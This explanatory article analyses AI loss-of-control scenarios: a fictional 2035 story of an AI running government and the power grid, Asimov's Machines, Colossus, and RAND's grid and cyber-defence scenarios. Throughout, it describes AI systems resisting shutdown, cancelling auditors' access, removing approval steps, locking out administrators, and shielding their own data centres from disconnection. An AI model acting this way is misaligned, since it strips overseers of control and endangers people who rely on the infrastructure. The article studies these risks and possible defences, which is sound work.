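# A fictional 2035 scenario: an AI system with authority over government and the power grid overrides its safeguards

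## The 2035 scenario step by step

The 2035 scenario is a fictional account of how people could lose control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system after putting it in charge of a country's government and electricity grid. It explores a possibility and does not predict that these events will happen, in 2035 or at any other time. The story illustrates *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. An operator has lost control of a running system if every command to it fails, but a chatbot ignoring one request is only a nuisance.

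The outline below is a common form of the story with no single author, and several published works share parts of it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a system that passes its safety tests despite a hidden goal of self-preservation and later becomes too costly to shut down. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), part of humanity accepts two AI systems as its new government. In Wood's *Dateline 1st January 2036* (2024), an isolated machine recalls the failure of AI governance.

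### The story

Around 2030 a company releases an AI system that plans and negotiates better than the officials who consult it. At first, ministers only ask it for advice. The advice turns out well, so the legislature passes a law that lets the system set budgets, grant permits and instruct agencies without a minister's signature. The companies that run the electricity grid also give it control, because it forecasts demand more accurately than their engineers and wastes less fuel. By 2035 the system handles the daily business of government and decides, minute by minute, which power stations run.

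Electricity bills fall, and blackouts become rare. The civil servants and control-room engineers who used to do the work retire, and nobody trains replacements. Meanwhile, the system designs and trains a more capable version of itself. The new version passes its tests, most of which the old version wrote, and replaces it.

The new version acts to keep itself running. At first this shows only in small things, such as a maintenance schedule that never cuts power to its own data centres. Then an auditor finds decisions that no law authorizes, and the cabinet orders a shutdown. The system cancels the auditor's access, removes the approval steps that used to delay its actions, and keeps working. Ministers discover that any order to stop it travels through equipment it runs, and that nobody else knows how to keep the power on. The story ends with the system still in charge.

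### The seven steps

The plot breaks down into seven steps:

1. A highly capable AI system exists.
2. It receives authority over government and the grid.
3. Society comes to depend on it.
4. It builds a successor.
5. The successor pursues its own continued operation.
6. The successor overrides its safeguards.
7. People cannot recover control.

The term "highly capable" in step 1 is vague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, lists abilities that a system would probably need before it could cause loss of control, including carrying out long plans, deceiving people, evading monitoring and copying itself. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough. The report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems fell short, but it noted that the length of task an AI agent could complete alone had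 been doubling about every seven months, so that conclusion could soon be out of date.

Step 2 concerns *delegated authority*, the power to make or carry out decisions that people or institutions have formally handed to an AI system. A statute that lets the system set electricity prices delegates authority, but a minister who always follows the system's advice has legally handed over nothing and can stop at any time. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, also distinguish affordances from permissions, which tend to be blurred in the story. An *affordance* is a means by which a system can act on the world, such as a data link to the circuit breakers in a substation. A *permission* is an authorization to use an affordance, with or without human approval. For example, the grid company might let the system open breakers by itself, or only after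 an engineer confirms. A system with the link but no authorization still has the means to black out a town, and only enforcement of the rule prevents it from doing so. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend limiting both affordances and permissions to what the task strictly requires.

By step 3 nobody has lost any formal power, but people's position has changed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disrupting the things they rely on is enough. The paper also lists a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening among the requirements for control. Once the last control-room engineers have retired, the country in the story has no such loop of its own for electricity. Its people still get the electricity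 they want, but only for as long as the system provides it.

Chin and colleagues add that control comes in levels. People can lose control over a lower-level matter, such as which power station runs tonight, without losing it over a higher-level one, such as whether the country keeps the system at all. The story moves from the lower level to the higher with little argument, which is a reasonable ground for doubting the ending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes passive loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI gradually weakens human control, from active loss of control, in which a system undermines the measures meant to contain it. The loss of control in the 2035 story begins as passive and becomes active at step 6.

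In step 4, a *successor* is a newer AI system that replaces an older one and was largely designed or trained by it. A company that lets its model choose the training data, run the training and write the tests has produced a successor in this sense, but engineers who only use an AI tool to tidy their code have not. The people who approve the handover to a successor rely on the old system for most of what they know about the new one.

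Step 5 involves several terms. *Misalignment* is a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. An *instrumental goal* is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a delivery robot goes to a charging point so that it can finish its round. *Self-preservation* means acting to keep oneself running, whether as a final goal or an instrumental one. The robot would show it by steering away from a technician who is about to switch it off. *Goal preservation* means acting to keep one's goals in force, even if another system carries them out. The robot would show it by letting the technician scrap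 it once a new robot had taken over the same round. These terms describe behaviour and don't imply that the machine feels anything.

In step 6, a *safeguard* is any measure meant to keep a system within bounds, such as training, tests, monitoring, approval steps, legal limits or an off switch. For example, a rule might require an engineer to confirm any disconnection of more than a thousand homes. The AI system could override this safeguard by disabling the software that enforces it or, without any hacking, by persuading the regulator to waive it.

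The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The capabilities come from step 1, the environment from steps 2 and 3, and the propensity from step 5. People choose the environment, or at least could refuse it, but nobody chooses the propensity.

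Self-preservation is only one possible cause. According to the report, a person might also instruct a system to undermine control. Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction without any misalignment could also set off a disaster once a system has enough access and authority. On their view, a government that had completely solved misalignment would still have reason to worry about steps 2 and 3.

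### When control is lost

Two widely used definitions of loss of control place it at different points in the story. One comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help AI developers comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI model, so losing any one of the three abilities is enough. Step 6 clearly meets this definition, since the cabinet orders a shutdown and the system carries on. Read literally, the definition could also cover step 5, where the successor already acts on a goal that nobody gave it and people therefore cannot reliably direct it, whether or not they have noticed.

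Read literally, the definition also covers events that have already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite an instruction to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought goods when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the drafters meant such cases. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which by definition has a significant impact on the EU market, and a mistaken purchase doesn't have that kind of impact. Their doubt seems right, which makes step 6 the natural place to apply the Code's definition.

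The other definition has changed between editions of the International AI Safety Report. The January 2025 edition described AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The system is outside anyone's control by step 6, which meets the first half of both wordings. Suppose the ministers could still stop it by blacking out the whole country for two weeks. That would be a terrible but clear path to regaining control, so on a strict reading the 2025 wording does not apply until step 7, when even that option has gone. The 2026 wording applies at step 6, because the dependence that built up in step 3 has already made recovery "extremely costly".

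Step 7 can therefore mean two things, and a careful account would specify which. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording and bases its classification of incidents on whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible. This distinction is sensible for emergency planning, since planners can still prepare for a costly recovery.

Stix and colleagues make a similar distinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Eight were cases of Bounded loss of control, where the harm is great but people can eventually contain it, perhaps with heavy losses. One of these, a story in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, fits both the Code's definition and the 2025 wording, even though people eventually take the systems offline. The other four were Strict, meaning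 permanent and as severe as possible, and all four ended in human extinction.

The 2035 story fits neither category well. Its outcome is permanent, but the population is alive and has electricity. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but they lacked data and used the same economic estimate for both, which leaves little room for permanent but moderately damaging outcomes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does allow for such outcomes, noting that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe.

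People living through these events would find it harder than a reader does to tell when control was lost. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because that point may be difficult to identify, especially in advance. The handover at step 4 makes it even harder. The older system did its job and stepped aside on schedule, so a check on that model alone would have found nothing wrong.

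### Why the grid matters for the off switch

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Operators track the balance through the frequency of the alternating current, which they hold close to 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the heavy spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls; when customers draw less, it rises. The generators' momentum slows this change for a few seconds, while automatic controls begin to adjust the output of many power stations at once. Operators can then call on reserves, such as standby plants or steelworks contracted to switch off at short notice. If supply still falls short, protective equipment starts to disconnect generators, which deepens the shortage and can bring down the entire grid. To prevent that collapse, operators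 use *load shedding*, deliberately cutting power to some users, for example by blacking out one district after another for two hours each.

Both the Code and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identify access to critical infrastructure as a source of risk, and the report gives energy grids as an example. The report focuses mainly on how much damage a system could do with that access. Authority over the grid also affects whether people can stop the system, in a way that authority over tax collection, for example, would not. An AI system runs on computers in data centres, and the simplest way to stop a computer that no longer responds to commands is to cut its power, but in the 2035 scenario the system helps run the power supply.

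If an engineer in the grid's control room tries to disconnect a data centre, the command passes through equipment that the system supervises, and the system could block or reverse it. If the system also has permission to decide which users lose power in a shortage, it can make its own data centres the last to be cut off. This would be less conspicuous than blocking a command. An outside observer would struggle to tell it from ordinary prudence, because a government that runs on those data centres would want them protected anyway.

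People can become too dependent on an AI system to shut it down, even when the off switch works. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects capable agents to embed themselves in power grids, financial systems and users' personal lives, "reducing our ability to deactivate them". People might then choose not to cut the power because hospitals and water pumps would stop along with the AI system.

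People could still switch the system off. Staff at a data centre can open its breakers by hand, whatever the grid's software does, provided they can get into the building and know which buildings matter. Large data centres also tend to have batteries and diesel generators, so cutting the grid supply might not stop the system at once, even if people ran every part of the grid themselves. Authority over the grid lets the system obstruct remote disconnection, and it means that some other methods would cause a general blackout. The strong form of step 7, where recovery is impossible, requires a further assumption, for instance that the system has copies in more places than people can reach.

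## Earlier fiction: Asimov's Machines and Colossus

Writers told versions of the 2035 story long before anyone had built a capable AI system. Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950 and closes his collection *I, Robot*. D. F. Jones published the novel *Colossus* in 1966, and Joseph Sargent directed a film of it, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in 1970. In each story, people let a machine take over a large part of government because they expect it to do the job better than they can, and by the end they cannot regain control.

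### "The Evitable Conflict"

The story takes place in 2052. Four giant computers, called the Machines, run the world economy, one for each of four regions. War, unemployment and famine have ended. Then small problems appear. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, output drops at the Almaden mercury mines in Spain, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off a few thousand workers. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, wants to know why, because the Machines should not make mistakes. He takes the problem to Susan Calvin, an expert on the behaviour of robots.

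Byerley has already ruled out two explanations, a fault in the Machines and bad data. The research director of the company that built the Machines insists that they correct themselves, though he admits that no human could check. Engineers had built an artificial brain to help them calculate a more complicated one, used that one to calculate the next, and arrived at the Machines after ten such rounds. The official who runs the Northern Region says that a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa.

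The remaining explanation is sabotage. Several people connected with the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who oppose the Machines. Byerley concludes that these members have been trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

Calvin replies to him that disobedience can't explain the errors, because the Machines correct for it. When an executive disobeys a Machine, it works out how far and in which direction he tends to stray. It then biases its next answer by the same amount, so that by disobeying he does what the Machine had calculated to be best. In her view, the Machines caused the failures deliberately, and each one weakened the influence of a member of the Society. A factory owner went out of business because the Machine let a more efficient competitor open in the same city and never warned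 him to modernize. The engineer in charge of the canal lost his position after a cave-in, protesting that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had since changed.

She derives their behaviour from the First Law of Robotics, Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Machines work for all humanity and not for any one person, so for them the law forbids harm to humanity, whether they cause it or merely fail to prevent it.
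2. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else.
3. The most likely cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
4. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves.
5. Only their organized opponents still threaten them, so they must remove those opponents from positions of influence, while hurting each person as little as possible.
6. People would be unhappy to learn that machines direct their future, and unhappiness is also a harm, so the Machines must not explain what they are doing.

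The third premise is the most important, and it holds only because the economy already depends on the Machines. But the head of the Tropic Region calls his Machine a labour-saving device and tells Byerley that his people could do without it, though perhaps not as well or as quickly. If he is right, people could retire the Machines gradually without much disruption, and the First Law would give the Machines much less reason to resist.

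Nobody in the story confirms Calvin's theory, and she admits it is a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. When Byerley's staff gave a Machine the steel figures and asked it to explain the discrepancy, it replied only that "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this as a refusal to explain. Her theory predicts the refusal as well as the failures, so it is hard to see what evidence Byerley could collect against it. He can't inspect the Machines, so he couldn't easily tell a fault from sabotage or a deliberate policy.

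### Colossus

In Jones's Cold War novel, the scientist Charles Forbin has spent twelve years building Colossus, a computer that will control the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America. In the first chapter, excerpted on BingeBooks, the President is impatient to switch it on. He wants relief from the responsibility for millions of lives, and says that Colossus "will take that buck". He also expects a machine to be safer than a person. SFFWorld's 2015 review, *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, quotes the assurance that the computer "shows no fear, no hate, no envy", and adds that the country hopes to save money on its army.

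Forbin has doubts and reminds the President of an insecticide that killed the insects that ate red mites. The mites thrived, and people had to abandon whole towns. The authorities could withdraw the insecticide, he says, but nobody will be able to withdraw Colossus, because "The whole point is the Project's unstoppability." Colossus also ran its own final check, over three days and nights, after a group of experts concluded that it would do this better than they could. The 2035 story has a similar weakness at the handover, where the old system writes most of the tests for the new one.

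The designers made interference impossible because a nuclear deterrent is of little use if the enemy can disable it, and a Soviet agent might find any off switch the Americans had installed for themselves. SFFWorld's reviewer finds this plausible but "not great". In the film, Colossus is deep in the Rocky Mountains, surrounded by a radioactive moat, and has its own nuclear reactor, so cutting the grid supply would not shut it down. Pynadath (2007), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, compares this with HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which an astronaut can deactivate. HAL came out of a space programme, whereas the military sponsors of Colossus worried more about other people than about the technology. Sci-fi Interfaces' analysis of the film, *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, describes the lack of any way to unplug the machine as the one part of the plot that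 is hard to believe. That seems fair, since a switch that needed several officials' keys would have kept out most saboteurs without also locking out the President.

Soon after activation, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks to be linked to it. Both governments agree. In the novel, Forbin thinks the request fits the computer's defence mission, while in the film, the President hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers begin with simple mathematics and soon exchange science that nobody can follow. Both governments fear for their military secrets and cut the link.

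The leaders cut only the line between the computers and leave both machines running, but Colossus and Guardian demand reconnection. When the leaders refuse, each computer fires a nuclear missile at the other's country. In the novel, the computers shoot down both missiles only after the leaders give in, and the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the Soviets restore the connection too late to save an oil field and a nearby town in Siberia.

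In both versions, the two governments later try to regain control by secretly disabling the warheads during maintenance, which Colossus can't carry out itself. In the novel, Colossus notices, detonates a warhead that technicians have tampered with, and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile to punish the Americans. In the film, Forbin's team also tries to overload the computer with a doctored test program. Colossus has the people responsible executed, lets the secret disarmament go on for a while, and then blows up missile sites in both countries.

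The film shows how a single affordance, if it is dangerous enough, can substitute for many others. As Sci-fi Interfaces notes, Colossus starts with the ability to launch missiles but not to aim them. It gains other abilities by threatening people. The governments retarget the missiles on its orders, and Forbin's staff install the cameras it wants and build it a voice.

Colossus also plans a more advanced computer. In the novel, it orders Forbin to build the machine on the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, and to evict everyone who lives there. The film moves the site to Crete, which has half a million inhabitants. In the film's closing broadcast, as TCM's *The Forbin Project* records it, Colossus speaks of a time when "I extend myself into more machines", which sounds more like expanding than being replaced. In the novel, the new machine seems to replace the old one and inherit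 its identity. BingeBooks' excerpt from *The Fall of Colossus*, the 1974 sequel, shows Forbin on the emptied island, still working as Director of Staff for a master called Colossus. Colossus apparently assumes that the new computer will share its goals.

### Which of the seven steps occur

| Step | "The Evitable Conflict" | *Colossus* (novel and film) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Highly capable system | Yes | Yes |
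| 2. Authority | Over the economy, by custom more than by law | Over nuclear weapons, by order of the President |
| 3. Dependence | Yes | Barely; threats take its place |
| 4. Successor | Only before the story begins, with engineers in charge | Colossus orders one, but the story ends before anyone builds it |
| 5. Self-preservation | Yes, in the Machines themselves | Yes, in Colossus and Guardian themselves |
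| 6. Override of safeguards | No; the First Law stays in force | Hardly; the designers left most safeguards out |
| 7. No recovery of control | Yes, if Calvin is right | Yes, at the end of both versions |

The machines in the two works gain authority in very different ways. In *Colossus*, the President signs a written order and then tells the world that its defence "has been the responsibility of a machine" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1967). Asimov describes no formal handover. Byerley points out that a Machine cannot enforce its instructions; people follow them because doing so has ended war and want. On a strict definition, that is not delegated authority, yet the head of the Eastern Region calls his own job largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. Asimov's story suggests that step 2 can happen without a law if step 3 goes far enough.

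Neither ending depends on a successor, because the system that people put in charge keeps control. Step 4 therefore complicates the 2035 story but is not essential to its outcome.

In both stories, machines take control without a working safeguard failing. Asimov's Machines never break the First Law, and Calvin argues that they take control by obeying it. In *Colossus*, people give up the means of control before the computer has done anything wrong. Better enforcement at step 6 would not have helped in either story, because Asimov's characters needed a better rule and Jones's needed to keep an off switch.

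Step 7 is less final than the novel implies. According to *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019), the rebels in the sequel strip Colossus of its memory by following instructions from Martians. The Martians then come to take half of the Earth's oxygen, and in the third book the humans have to switch Colossus back on to defend themselves.

### Whether the machines have human motives

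A common objection to stories like these is that they give machines human motives. People want power and fear death because they evolved, and a computer would do neither unless a novelist wrote it that way. Critics do describe Colossus this way. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* calls the computer "arrogant" and refers to "ambitions of its own". One can test the objection by removing every emotion from the machine, leaving only its assigned goal, and asking whether it would still do the same things.

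Asimov's Machines could not obey an order to shut down if the shutdown would harm humanity, because the First Law outranks obedience. Calvin says that they lack personality, and her argument does not require them to enjoy power or dread destruction. They act from their assigned rule. They preserve themselves "for us", and by the same reasoning they would have to accept their own dismantling if that were better for humanity. Asimov gave his robots a separate law of self-protection, which ranks below obedience to human orders, but Calvin does not use it because the First Law is enough for her argument.

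Asimov gives the Machines a humane understanding of harm. They count hurt pride as an injury and know that a ruined factory owner needs another job. The objection that he gives them human traits has some force here, but this trait makes the story too optimistic about machines and doesn't weaken the argument that such machines would protect themselves.

In the film, Colossus announces that its purpose was to prevent war and that it has done so. Cynthia C. Scott, writing in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, accepts this explanation and argues that the computer has to control the species that starts wars in order to secure peace. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, wars have killed between 150 million and 1 billion people, so for a machine that counted only such deaths, ending war would justify a million more. On this reading, self-preservation is again a means to a goal, because Colossus cannot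 prevent wars if it is disconnected. Many other goals would give a machine the same reason to stay connected.

This reading works only if the assigned goal was to prevent war in general. The President wanted a machine to defend his own country, and a machine with that goal would not destroy Los Angeles. The designers may have specified a broader goal than they meant, which would be an ordinary case of misalignment and would require no human motive.

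Other parts of the plot are harder to derive from either goal. In the film's broadcast, Colossus promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease and to pursue "the wider fields of truth and knowledge". In both versions it predicts that people will come to love it. That prediction might be propaganda, since willing subjects are easier to rule. But nobody asked Colossus to pursue knowledge, so "ambitions of its own" seems a fair description.

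Neither version settles whether Colossus also values survival for its own sake, because nobody offers it a choice between survival and peace. The plot doesn't depend on the answer. Colossus is so hard to stop mostly because its designers made it impregnable before they switched it on.

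## A 2025 scenario in which AI takes over the power grid

Colossus controlled nuclear missiles from the day its makers switched it on. In two newer stories, the AI systems have ordinary jobs, but people still lose control of them. One balances an electricity grid, and the other keeps hackers out of computer networks. Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux published both stories in July 2025, as Scenarios 1 and 4 of "Not Just Superintelligence: The Many Risks of Near-Future AGI". *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide variety of tasks.

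The essay appeared in a newsletter from the policy research organisation RAND. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd introduced the newsletter as an experiment in sharing "insights, hypotheses, and ideas" alongside RAND's longer research. The scenarios are therefore best read as hypotheses about how things could go wrong.

### Scenario 1: blackouts to balance the grid

American utilities give increasingly powerful AI systems much of the control of the grid. As Stix and colleagues summarise the plot, these systems turn out to be optimising for the wrong reward target, so the score they maximise differs from what the utilities wanted.

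Real utilities have reasons to consider such a handover, and preventing blackouts might be one of them. RAND's *The Promise and Peril of AI in the Power Grid* (2024) argues that running a modern grid means analysing data faster and in larger volumes than human operators can manage alone. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that better demand forecasts let operators schedule reserves in time and avoid the stress that leads to rolling blackouts.

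In the story, the AI systems cause the blackouts by routinely cutting off customers to keep the grid in balance. This practice, called load shedding, is normally an emergency measure. As it becomes less effective, the blackouts become longer and more frequent. Infrastructure fails and the public panics. People buy batteries, which adds to demand, and the AI systems respond by taking control of generation at power plants and limiting battery production.

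By 2028 some of the systems block human intervention entirely, and governments lose control of the energy supply. The AI systems target military bases as inefficient users. China accuses the United States of unleashing destabilizing AI and threatens to intervene. Nations then pull AI out of their critical infrastructure, but public services get worse and unrest grows.

The system's suppression of batteries suggests that its wrong target was to reduce consumption. Batteries would help a system match supply and demand, since they can charge during a surplus and discharge during a shortage. Blackouts would reduce consumption very effectively, because customers without power use no electricity.

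This scenario ends more mildly than the 2035 story, in which the AI system also runs the government. Here, ministers still have a government and can order the AI removed. The scenario's largest gap is that it doesn't explain how anyone carries out that order when some of the systems are blocking all human intervention.

### Scenario 4: shutdown as a threat

The fourth scenario, "CyberChain Reaction", is about an AI system that defends computer networks. It sharply reduces security incidents, and by 2027 organisations in many sectors rely on it. In 2028 it begins to push for "perfect security". It floods security teams with alerts, acts without waiting for them, and flags human delays as a risk. Then it locks out administrators and restricts access to the systems they manage.

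The new restrictions disrupt government, banking, healthcare and transport. When people try to shut the AI down, it treats the attempts as threats, revokes more administrators' privileges and tightens the restrictions further. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI has embedded itself in backups and firmware (the software built into devices) and resists removal. Recovery is slow because there are few staff and records are inaccessible, and the United States asks other countries for aid.

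This plot explains more clearly than Scenario 1 why a system might override its safeguards. An approval step takes time, during which an intruder can do damage. If the system's score counts only security incidents, removing the approval step improves the score. The score doesn't count the harm to a hospital that can't open its own records. Kalra and Boudreaux describe the AI as unaware that it is undermining the functions it was supposed to protect.

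### Whether step 5 needs self-preservation

One of these systems is trying to make the grid efficient and the other to keep networks secure. People lose control of both, though neither has survival as a goal for its own sake. In the 2035 story, by contrast, the successor pursues its own continued operation at step 5.

The defence system behaves in a self-preserving way, which has two possible explanations. The system might work out that it cannot protect the network after a shutdown, which would make survival an instrumental goal. Or it might mistake the shutdown for an attack. A real attacker would have good reason to disable the defences first, so an administrator who disables them could look like an attacker. The second explanation doesn't require the system to plan ahead or represent its own survival.

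In Scenario 1, it is unclear whether the AI systems would even try to prevent their own replacement. They block intervention in the energy supply, which is a different behaviour. Nothing in the plot gives one of these systems a reason to resist being replaced by a new model with the same target, but it would have a reason to resist an engineer who left it running and reconnected the customers it had cut off.

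Step 5 could therefore make a weaker assumption than it does in the 2035 story. The plot only needs the system to pursue a goal that human intervention would interfere with. This assumption is safer because it covers many goals besides survival. Neither scenario needs the AI to build a successor.

The weaker assumption also gives people more ways to prevent the disaster. Designers could make the grid system's score fall steeply whenever a customer loses power. They could give the defence system a reliable way to recognise an authorised shutdown order and make obeying it part of the job. Neither measure is certain to work, since a system can learn a different target from the one its designers intended. But both involve specifying an ordinary task, and engineers can test much of that specification before handing over any controls.

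### What the blackouts would cost

Stix and colleagues estimated the economic damage from Scenario 1 in their survey of loss-of-control scenarios. The story doesn't include a figure for undelivered electricity, so they assumed that 5 to 15% of demand in the European Union and the United States would go unmet for three months. They then multiplied the missing electricity by its *value of lost load*, an estimate of the average cost to customers of going without a unit of electricity they wanted.

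This value is much higher than the price of electricity. A bakery that loses a few dollars' worth of electricity also loses the day's bread. Economists estimate the value by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by adding up lost production and spoiled goods. Stix and colleagues used a range of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or $10 to $15 per kilowatt-hour. An American home uses very roughly 30 kilowatt-hours a day, which might cost about $5. At $10 to $15 per kilowatt-hour, a day without that electricity would count as a loss of $300 to $450.

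| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet for three months | 5% | 15% |
| Missing electricity, EU | 33.8 million MWh | 101.25 million MWh |
| Missing electricity, US | 48.24 million MWh | 144.72 million MWh |
| Total | 82.04 million MWh | 245.97 million MWh |
| Value of lost load | $10,000 per MWh | $15,000 per MWh |
| Cost | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The average of the two cases is about $2.26 trillion. The published table gives the low case as $0.82 billion, but the multiplication and the published average both show that it should be $0.82 trillion. The misprint matters because Stix and colleagues classify anything below about $1.4 billion as a Deviation, which is too small to count as loss of control. The misprinted figure would put the low case in that category, while the correct figure is nearly 600 times the threshold.

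Another estimate suggests that $10,000 per MWh may be too high. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. At average American consumption, those people and the businesses around them would go without about 22 million MWh. The damage would therefore be about $4,600 per MWh, less than half the value in the low case. Even at that rate, the low case would cost over $370 billion, far above the threshold.

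The result depends heavily on the assumed share and duration. If the blackouts lasted six months, the cost would double. The calculation also doesn't include who loses power, which matters. If the utilities spread a 5% shortage evenly, every customer would lose about 72 minutes a day, and most people could plan around that. The same shortage could instead leave one region dark for the whole three months, and water treatment, refrigeration and hospitals there would fail.

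The values come from outages of 8 to 16 hours, which Stix and colleagues use to approximate long or rolling blackouts. Over three months, people would adapt, for example by buying generators, which would lower the cost of each missing unit. But shortages of food and medicine would build up and raise it. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

The estimate has no separate figure for deaths, damaged equipment, the throttled battery industry, the confrontation with China or the decline in public services after the AI is gone. It covers only the EU and the United States, although the story ends with energy systems destabilized worldwide. Stix and colleagues call their assumptions conservative, and for these reasons they probably are. They do not estimate how likely the scenario is, so $2.26 trillion is not an expected loss.

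The figure for Scenario 4 is much rougher. It comes from scaling up the damage from two hurricanes, Sandy and Maria, as if each had struck the whole United States, which gives a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The upper figure is based on Maria, which cost Puerto Rico 87% of a year's economic output. An AI system that locks out administrators does not destroy houses and power lines as a hurricane does, so the midpoint of $13.3 trillion seems a poor basis for ranking Scenario 4 above Scenario 1.

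### Obstacles in the grid itself

Grid planners also use the value of lost load when they decide how much to spend on avoiding blackouts. If software counts a $10,000 penalty for every megawatt-hour it fails to deliver, it will try almost everything else before cutting customers off, since most power stations can generate a megawatt-hour for a small fraction of that. For Scenario 1 to happen, the designers must have omitted this penalty, set it far too low, or trained a system that did not learn to apply it. An experienced utility should catch the first two mistakes, but the third is harder to rule out.

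A system with the wrong target would still need the means to act on it across a large area. GovAI studied outside attackers and found no single technical bottleneck. The main constraint was the capacity to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, and a $100 billion blackout would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. A utility that gives an AI system its controls removes much of this difficulty, because the system no longer has to break in. Scenario 1 therefore depends more on delegated authority than on extraordinary hacking skill. Four features of real grids would still hinder the system.

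Automatic protection devices at substations and power stations measure local conditions and disconnect endangered equipment within a fraction of a second, without waiting for instructions from a control room. *Assured autonomy* (2025) lists three fixed limits: supply must balance demand, lines must stay within their heat and voltage limits, and the grid must remain stable if a credible failure occurs.

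These limits would make it hard for an AI system to wreck equipment by overloading it, but they wouldn't prevent deliberate blackouts. When an operator disconnects a town, supply can fall along with demand, and every line can stay within its limits. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which repairs faults on simulated networks by adjusting generators, switching lines or curtailing customers' supply, repeating until its checks find no violations. Curtailment is a legitimate repair in an emergency, but if the checks cover only voltages and overloads, a network can pass them with many customers disconnected.

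Protection matters more for how the scenario ends. If it works, the generators and transformers survive and people have a working grid to take back. It would fail only if the AI system had authority over the protective settings at a great many sites and the engineers who inspect those settings missed the changes.

Crews can operate many breakers by hand. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the utilities restored it within hours, largely by sending staff to the substations. In Scenario 1, utilities could try to do the same when the AI systems block commands from the control room.

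Running the grid by hand would be much harder across a continent. Crews would have to reach thousands of sites, balance supply and demand by telephone, and stop the AI system from undoing their work by disconnecting its remote controls as they go. Manual operation would fail if there were too few trained people, or if utilities had installed equipment that nobody could operate locally. Step 3 of the 2035 story creates a shortage of trained people, because the control-room engineers retire without replacements. Scenario 1 reaches its crisis by 2028, too soon for most of today's engineers to have left or forgotten how to do the job. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends analogue backups for infrastructure as a defence against rogue AI, and these would make the takeover harder in the 2035 story as well.

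The mainland United States has three largely separate grids, and dozens of organisations balance supply and demand within them. Continental Europe shares one synchronised grid, but national operators run their own parts of it. Each of these operators would have to decide to hand control to an AI system. The cost estimate assumes shortages on both sides of the Atlantic, but no power line connects them, so an American blackout could not spread to Europe. For Europe to have shortages too, its operators would need to have installed AI systems with a similar flaw.

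That could happen if a few companies supplied most of the world's grid software, even if the systems didn't coordinate. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) models a grid whose participants each use AI to pursue their own interests. In that model, wider use of AI could make the grid less efficient if enough participants use it, nothing constrains their possible actions, and clearly inefficient decisions can occur. Lost efficiency is far less severe than months of blackouts, but the result suggests that regulators could prevent some of the harm by limiting what each system may do, even if they can't make every operator choose a different supplier.

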